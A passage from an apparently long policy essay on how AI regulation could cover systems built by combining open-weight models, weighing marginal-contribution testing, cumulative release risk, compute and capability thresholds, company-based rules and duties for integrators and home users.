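- the evaluators brought out the model's full abilities.

Partner models make each of these harder to justify. For example, B might fail every two-step task alone because it cannot program, so its failure would be weak evidence about whether B and A could complete a dangerous one together. B's developer could report that it tested B with A and two other public models, in systems of up to three models, with 256 attempts per task and a budget of $50,000. It should also state that it did not test retrained partners, hosted models, larger systems or any model released after a certain date.

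Publishing all the details could be dangerous, because a list of the partners that raised B's score the most would help an attacker build the system. Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers should not publish information that would alert attackers to new threats. The developer could give the prompts and the names of the best partners to a regulator or an outside reviewer, and publish only the general limits of the tests.

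Barnett and Thiergart go further and suggest that regulators could stop AI development, and some deployments, when developers cannot justify their assumptions. They think many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a strict version of the rule would probably stop most frontier development. Disclosure would be useful even without such a rule, because a reader who knows that nobody tested B with a strong programming model can run that test.

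### How much does one release add?

Once the evaluator has a score for B with its best partners, the next question is how much of that score depends on B. The marginal contribution of a model is

best score with the model − best score without it

An evaluator should compare the strongest systems that people could build from the available models, with and without the new model, on the same budget. In the two-model assistant, A is public and scores 60. With B and a 90% accurate router, the best score becomes 40 + 40 × 0.9 = 76. Releasing B adds 16 points and takes the best available system over the threshold of 70.

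Comparing B alone with A alone would give a difference of 60 − 60 = 0. An evaluator could correctly say that an equally capable model was already public and still miss everything B adds.

If someone has published an equivalent of B, people can already build a system that scores 76, so releasing B adds nothing to the best score. If the public models instead include C from the table above, which scores 75 on chemistry, A and C together already reach 74.5, and B raises the best two-model score by only 1.5 points.

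It matters whether the equivalent model is open-weight or hosted. If another company hosts the only model like B, B contributes nothing while attackers can use that service, but 16 points if the company later withdraws it or blocks them. For an open-weight release, the evaluator should therefore calculate the contribution both with and without the hosted models, and give more weight to the larger figure.

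The result also depends on the order of releases. If B had come first, A would have added the 16 points. If both developers planned to release on the same day and each tested only with models that were already public, both would find a score of 60 and miss the 76 possible with A and B together. Developers could reduce this problem by telling a regulator about planned releases or by testing again soon after release.

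A developer could also make its model's contribution look small by searching hard for strong systems without the model and only briefly for systems with it. The evaluator should spend the same effort on both searches. This roughly doubles the work, but some results from the first search will be useful in the second.

### When every release looks harmless

Small contributions can add up to a large one. In another version of the example, A is public and seven developers release chemistry models one after another. Each new model scores 5 points higher on chemistry than the last, and all score 40 on programming. The table shows the best score from A and the newest chemistry model using a 90% accurate router.

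| New model's chemistry score | Best available score | Added by this release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (A alone) | 60 | |
| 50 | 62.5 | 2.5 |
| 55 | 64.75 | 2.25 |
| 60 | 67 | 2.25 |
| 65 | 69.25 | 2.25 |
| 70 | 71.5 | 2.25 |
| 75 | 73.75 | 2.25 |
| 80 (the same as B) | 76 | 2.25 |

A rule that allowed any release adding less than 3 points would allow all seven. Together they add 16 points, the same as B added when it was the first good chemistry model.

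A common criticism of judging releases by the risk they add is that small increases can compound across releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and says that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on the total risk they will tolerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning. Raman and colleagues call comparison with earlier open-weight releases a "slippery slope". Wallace and colleagues, who relied partly on such comparisons for gpt-oss, also say that developers need to consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step.

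A fixed limit on the best available score would catch the fifth release in the table, which raises that score to 71.5. Its developer could fairly complain that it added only 2.25 points while the four before it together added 9.25, but any limit on a shared total has this problem. Evaluators could spot the trend earlier by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date as well as with those available the day before its release. The developer of the fourth release would then know that public systems had gained 9.25 points and were less than a point below the limit.

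Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold, and they argue that a society with better defences can tolerate more capable models. In the example, stronger checks on orders for dangerous chemicals might justify a higher limit, but an increase in the number of public chemistry models would not.

### When worst-case pairing would block everything

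The opposite danger is that testing with the best partners would block almost every release. Once A and B are public, anyone can use them to build a system that scores 76. A rule against releasing any model that could be part of a set scoring above 70 would then block even a weather-forecasting model, because an attacker could add it to A and B and the set would still score 76 if the weather model were never used.

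Measuring marginal contribution solves this version of the problem, since the weather model adds nothing to the score of 76. An evaluator can therefore choose to treat a release as dangerous only if the best system with the model scores above the limit and the model makes a real contribution to that score. A contribution smaller than the measurement error would not count unless more testing confirmed it. For the series of chemistry models, the evaluator would need to measure precisely enough to detect a contribution of 2.25 points, or compare each release with the models available on an earlier date.

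The objection is stronger when the contribution is real but depends on an unlikely system. Suppose B adds 16 points only if an attacker has a nearly perfect selector, rents a lot of computing power and already knows enough chemistry to recognise a good answer. Koessler and colleagues argue that capability thresholds can be too restrictive if developers consider whether harm is possible but not how likely it is. The threat scenario helps by limiting the test to partners and budgets that a particular attacker could plausibly have. But the evaluator still has to judge what is plausible, and for open weights that judgement has to hold for as long as people use them.

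A small contribution should also prompt more testing before a ban. Raman and colleagues warn against setting limits so low that any detectable increase in capability counts as intolerable, because developers would then have less reason to look for small increases. If B added 2 points, its developer could test it with more partners and on more tasks to see whether it ever added more.

When the contribution is large, the developer still has options between publishing the weights and abandoning the model. Tse and colleagues suggest staged release, access for vetted researchers, or offering the model as a service while the evaluation continues. B's developer could offer B with filters on dangerous chemistry questions and watch what customers connect it to. This would give up some benefits of open weights, such as letting defenders adapt B and run it on their own computers, but the developer could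 still withdraw B if someone built a system that its tests had missed.

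## Could thresholds be written for systems instead of models?

Legislators could write thresholds for whole systems, and researchers have proposed several things to measure. Adding up the components' training compute, or testing the finished product, would cover the two-model assistant, but rules for large companies probably would not. None of the proposals would do much about a person who downloads A and B and connects them at home, which is one reason to keep thresholds for models as well.

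### Adding up the components

The smallest change to the EU's rule would be to add up the training compute of every model in a system. The assistant's total is 1.248 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would exceed the threshold of 10^25. The third party would have to report this, since nobody else knows which models it has connected. It could do so before selling anything, as long as the developers of A and B published the models' training compute or enough detail to estimate it.

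However, the total is a poor guide to what a system can do. Suppose a museum's audio guide uses one model of 6 × 10^24 FLOP to transcribe visitors' questions and another of 6 × 10^24 to answer them. Its total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although connecting the models adds little except the ability to take spoken questions. Any product that calls a single model above 10^25, even a shop's customer-service chatbot, would also exceed the threshold. But a system that lets A try every task 20 times would stay at 6 × 10^24, because it contains only one model.

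Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a more careful count in the appendixes to his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). His "output compute" covers every computation that could have changed a given answer. That includes the training of each network involved and of any network whose output helped to train it, up to the point where a person significantly changed the material. Each computation counts once, so the training of a shared base model is not counted twice. The table compares this count with a simple sum for an answer that uses every component, and leaves out inference and the generation of training data.

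| Version of the assistant | Simple sum (FLOP) | Output compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and the coordinator, all trained separately | 1.248 × 10^25 | 1.248 × 10^25 |
| A and B share a base of 5 × 10^24 | 1.248 × 10^25 | 7.48 × 10^24 |
| A smaller model of 3 × 10^24, distilled from B, replaces B | 9.48 × 10^24 | 1.548 × 10^25 |

With a simple sum, the third party could get below the threshold by replacing B with a distilled copy. Using output compute prevents this because B's training still counts. But output compute varies between answers. If the coordinator sends a chemistry question only to B, for example, it is 6.48 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator would presumably have to use the highest figure across all answers.

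Text from the internet is harder to account for. Aguirre would count a computation unless there is a clear reason to think it could not have affected the answer. If A's developer trained it on web pages that ChatGPT wrote, the compute used to train ChatGPT's model would count towards A's answers, unless people had substantially edited the pages. Many recent models might exceed 10^25 FLOP this way, and nobody could calculate the exact figure. The European Commission avoids this problem by excluding public synthetic data, but that creates the loophole described earlier.

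### Converting inference compute into training compute

A small model that works on a problem for a long time can match a larger model that answers at once. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore recommend that regulators treat a model that uses an unusually large amount of inference compute as if it had been trained with more compute.

They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute usually saves a factor of about 100 in training compute. By this estimate, A would count as a model of

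6 × 10^24 × 100 = 6 × 10^26 FLOP

which is 60 times the EU's threshold and 6 times California's. In mathematics and coding, the gains continue for longer. There, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the inference compute saves a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in training.

A would cross the EU's threshold well before that. It needs the equivalent of only 1.67 times its training compute to reach 10^25. If inference compute substitutes for training compute at the same rate for small increases, about twice the normal inference compute would be enough, so running A three times on each question would put it over the threshold. Reaching 10^26 would take between 17 and 68 times the normal inference compute.

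The normal amount of computation per request is also unclear. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, Pistillo and Villalobos put it at around 10^11 operations. Such a model uses roughly that much to generate one token, and an ordinary reply contains hundreds of tokens. A regulator who took the baseline literally would find that almost every reply used far too much computation. Their worked example also mistakenly describes an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 as three factors of ten instead of four.

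The exchange rate depends heavily on the task. In one set of mathematics results that Pistillo and Villalobos use, taking ten times as many samples helped as much as five times the training compute. Extra samples help less when the system has no good selector. In gpt-oss's multiple-choice biology tests, voting added nothing, so the extra samples replaced no training compute. At the other extreme, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites an OpenAI researcher's claim that having models reason before they answer was like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Depending on which figure a regulator used, A could count as a model trained with anywhere from 6 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^29 FLOP.

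A's developer can't report this number before release because it doesn't know how much compute each user will use. The duty would have to begin when people use A, and it might end whenever a user chose fewer attempts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes such a count as potentially impractical, partly because developers rarely publish data on inference compute and partly because new techniques keep making inference cheaper.

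Pistillo and Villalobos think developers may not exploit this loophole much, since heavy inference makes every request more expensive. That is a good argument about products with millions of customers, but it is weaker for an attacker with one task, who can afford hundreds of attempts, as in the earlier hacking example.

A cruder option is to lower the training threshold to allow for what users might do later. Heim and Koessler report that improvements made after the main training run can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They don't recommend building this into the threshold, but dividing 10^25 by 20 would give 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A and B would exceed that, and the coordinator would fall just below it. But many more developers would have to report. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024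 and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24, but there were hundreds of models above 10^23.

This adjustment would apply to each model separately, so it would still not measure what A and B gain from working together.

### Limiting how fast a system can compute

Governments could also limit the rate of inference. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre proposes that no more than 10^27 FLOP should go into any AI output and that no system should run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers and operators would report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. They would start with quarterly estimates and eventually attach to every output a cryptographic proof of the compute used.

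Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the chips. A chip can have a list of the other chips it may connect to, which limits the size of a cluster, or it can have a licence that expires after a certain number of operations. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so he thinks governments could verify compliance without monitoring most computer users.

The assistant's total is about 80 times below the cap. Its output compute is above the reporting level, but Aguirre's reporting rule refers to "models", and none of the three models exceeds 10^25 FLOP alone. The assistant is even further below the limits on speed. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a model like A would have to generate 5 million tokens per second to reach the reporting level for speed, 10^18 FLOP per second, which Aguirre equates to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A thousand copies of A, each writing 50 tokens per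 second, would use 10^16 FLOP per second, a hundredth of that level.

Aguirre's approximation counts the speed of the whole cluster, so a company serving enough customers could exceed the reporting level with a harmless product. The rate therefore measures the size of an operation better than the ability of one user's system. That suits Aguirre's aim of preventing runaway development of superintelligence. He considers compute limits too blunt for lesser dangers and would use liability and safety standards for those.

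Fixed limits also become less effective as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI systems, a cap of 10^27 would be ten times too high after about two and a half years.

### Testing the finished system

A capability threshold for the finished system would measure what regulators care about. With a 90% accurate router, the assistant scores 76 on the invented test and exceeds the threshold of 70. The third party's duty to report the result would begin once it had a working system.

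Heim and Koessler reject capability tests as a first filter because the results come too late, after a developer has trained the model. This matters less for an assembler. The third party can connect A and B cheaply, test the assistant before selling it and abandon it without losing a large investment. But the test still comes too late for the developers of A and B, who have already published the weights.

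The result also depends on which version the third party tests. With a router that is 70% accurate, the assistant scores 68 and passes. If the third party raises the router's accuracy to 90% a month later, the score rises by 8 points, although A and B are unchanged. The law would have to specify which changes require a new test. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it makes little sense to require major disclosures after every small change to a model or its scaffolding, but a general definition of a "new" model could easily miss the changes that matter.

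Testing everything would also be expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that without a compute filter, companies would run thousands of evaluations on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and many startups could not afford them. The problem would be worse for systems, since people can build many of them from the same few models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that capability thresholds can also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities if finding one triggers new duties. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that developers have little incentive to build the most powerful attack system they can around their own model, because they might have to admit that such attacks work and that they can't prevent them. Narayanan and Kapoor would have outside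 testers lead this work.

Aguirre's proposed safety tiers show how a qualitative test could account for models being combined. A system moves up a tier for each of three properties it has: strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A general system counts as strongly intelligent only if it matches human experts across a broad range of tasks. Model A might match experts only in programming and model B only in chemistry, so neither would qualify. An assistant that combined enough such specialists could qualify, and its provider would need a safety case and independent audits before deployment. Regulators would still have to decide how many subjects count as a broad range.

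### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The rules could therefore apply before a company has trained a particular model. They say legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

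One reason they give for this approach is that models can be used in combination. They argue that dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are not necessarily less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They also imagine a company with two models, a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Together, the two could pose serious risks that neither poses alone.

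Under a company-based rule, the developer would not have to decide whether the pair was a new model. It might report regularly on any major new capabilities in its models or systems. It might also have to disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, including "integrating an existing model into a new system". Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to US bank regulation. A bank's products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, which is not usually true of a drug that has already left the factory.

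A company might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common control tests in banking. They also expect such attempts to be obvious, because few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

These rules would work well for a large company that builds an assistant from its own models, but they would probably not cover the two-model assistant. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, training A cost about $4 million, and training the coordinator cost the third party about $340,000. Even if A's true cost was ten times higher, its developer could be far below $1 billion. If a very large company had trained A, the rules would cover that company, but not the third party that later connected A to B.

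American states use company size more narrowly. Three have enacted laws on safety frameworks for frontier AI, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation from the advocacy group ARI. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. This revenue test applies in addition to the 10^26 compute threshold, so it exempts smaller companies from some duties but doesn't cover a high-revenue company whose models are all below the compute threshold.

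According to an article in Lawfare, the US executive branch is actively considering another company-based option, a self-regulatory organisation that would write legally binding rules for all frontier AI developers. Developers could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The organisation would also leave out a small company that only assembles other people's models, unless it defined its membership broadly.

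### Duties for hosts and integrators

The company that connects A and B, often called the integrator, knows more about the combination than either developer. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet certain standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This duty would cover many integrators. Because hosting would trigger it, no one would need to measure compute or capability.

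They think it is easier to detect misuse afterwards than to build a model that refuses every harmful request. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, whereas a model may receive only one. An orchestrated system makes this difference larger. If separate companies host A and B, A's host might see only a request for some code, and B's host only a question about chemistry. The third party that runs the coordinator can see the whole task.

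Aguirre also proposes strict liability for harm caused by systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. All the parties responsible for the product would share this liability and have to settle among themselves who paid what, which would give A's developer, B's developer and the third party a reason to exchange information. But they could avoid strict liability by showing that the system's compute was below a set level, which would be at most a tenth of the caps. If legislators set that level at 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP per second, the assistant would probably be exempt.

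A threshold for integrators could combine a compute total with a capability test. For example, anyone who offered a system built with more than 10^25 FLOP of total training compute might have to run a short standard test, and a full evaluation only if the system scored above 60. The museum could stop after running the short test on its audio guide, but the assistant would score 76 and need the full evaluation. The law would also have to cover people who give systems away, because someone who sells and hosts nothing could still publish the coordinator with instructions for downloading A and B.

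### A private user at home

Suppose someone downloads A, B and the coordinator and runs them privately. If A and B each have 100 billion parameters, stored at four bits per parameter, the two models take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an expensive workstation. At 20 tokens per second, the assistant uses about 4 × 10^12 FLOP per second, 250,000 times less than Aguirre's reporting level.

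A law could require this user to add up the models' training compute, count inference or test the assistant. But a regulator would have no practical way to know the assistant existed unless the user reported it, and a user who planned to cause harm would be unlikely to do so. The company-based proposals would not apply, and Aguirre's liability rules expressly exclude end users.

Controls on chips could in principle extend to a home computer. Aguirre intends them for large clusters, but he acknowledges that as hardware gets faster, they would gradually cover smaller clusters and perhaps single chips. Even then, a meter that only counts operations could not distinguish someone planning an attack from someone analysing laboratory data. Limits low enough to stop the assistant would also stop a lot of ordinary computing.

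Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that company-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They say "we do not have any very good answer" for the risks from those models. Strict rules on using or possessing powerful models might become necessary, but they would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack.

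Narayanan and Kapoor also put most of the defence outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites can stop a phishing message whether a person or an AI system wrote it. They argue that the difficult steps in making a biological weapon include obtaining materials and growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself. Defences at those points don't depend on how many models the attacker used.

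### The case for keeping model thresholds

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, no one can prevent a private user from obtaining it. A threshold for models gives the developer a duty before release, which is a good reason to keep such thresholds even if legislators add others for systems. But this works only if the model is above the threshold and the resulting evaluation includes other models it is likely to be combined with.

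Like Heim and Koessler, Transformer's article defends compute thresholds only as a first filter, and it argues that the alternatives would be worse filters. User numbers and demonstrated impact are less closely related to a model's performance than training compute is, and regulators can measure them only after deployment. The article also notes that the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

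The multi-model experiments give this argument some support. The leading systems relied on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and NVIDIA's system scored much lower without GPT-5. A filter that catches the strongest single models will therefore catch important components of the strongest known combinations. The filter is much less useful for A and B, which are both below the threshold.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for company-based rules, has long criticised compute thresholds. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), he points out that compute is a cost, which companies try to reduce even without regulation. He gives the example of an open Cohere model that, a year after the original GPT-4, outperformed it with roughly an eighteenth as many parameters. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow, so a threshold based on their size conflicts less with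 their normal incentives.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as A was, would perform about as well as one trained nine months earlier with 1.2 × 10^25. Three years after a model is trained at the EU's threshold, 6.25 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough to match its performance. Better algorithms therefore make more models below the threshold useful as components each year.

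Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but then many more companies would have to comply. If they instead raised it to keep pace with the largest models, Ball argues, they would regulate only the biggest companies, while smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. Defenders of the threshold can accept this for dangers that appear first at the frontier, but it is a serious problem for combinations of open-weight models, where the danger may come from older abilities that have become cheap and widely available.

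New ways of developing models also weaken the first filter. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says that ever larger pre-training runs helped regulators by making AI development relatively transparent, predictable and centralised. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that spent time reasoning before it answered, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed bill. Transformer's article says legislators could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or could cover any model as capable as those above the threshold, though it calls this last option "a bit of a fudge".

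Ball's objection about decentralised training is less convincing. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024), he warns that developers could split a training run among several data centres and stay below a reporting threshold at each one. This would make the run harder to detect, but it would not change the model's total compute or the developer's legal duty to report it. According to Transformer's article, a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

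Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions such as sexual images of children, people can't judge safety from the model alone. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the link in it leads to a malicious website, so it can't prevent phishing without refusing to write ordinary emails. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and some other failures.

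This is a strong objection to declaring a model safe because it passed a test. It is weaker against using a threshold to decide which models to test, because that requires only that some models give attackers more help than others. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to study what attackers can do with the most advanced models, as an early warning. Their argument also applies to thresholds for systems, because the two-model assistant may know no more than B does about why someone wants a chemical synthesis. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it.

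Legislators could also set lower model thresholds for particular subjects. President Biden's order required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. The protein-design model ESM3, which falls outside the EU's stricter duties, would have exceeded that level about tenfold. A lower threshold can cover a specialist component before anyone connects it to a language model. It would not cover B, a general language model that is good at chemistry, and some dangerous specialist models may need so little compute that no practical threshold would cover them.

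The two sides agree more on how to design a law than a reader would expect from their arguments. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could use a model threshold as its trigger and then apply duties to the whole company. A developer that had trained one model with 10^26 FLOP would have to consider its smaller models too, including how they work together. Such a law would still not cover the two-model assistant, because no company involved has trained a model that large.
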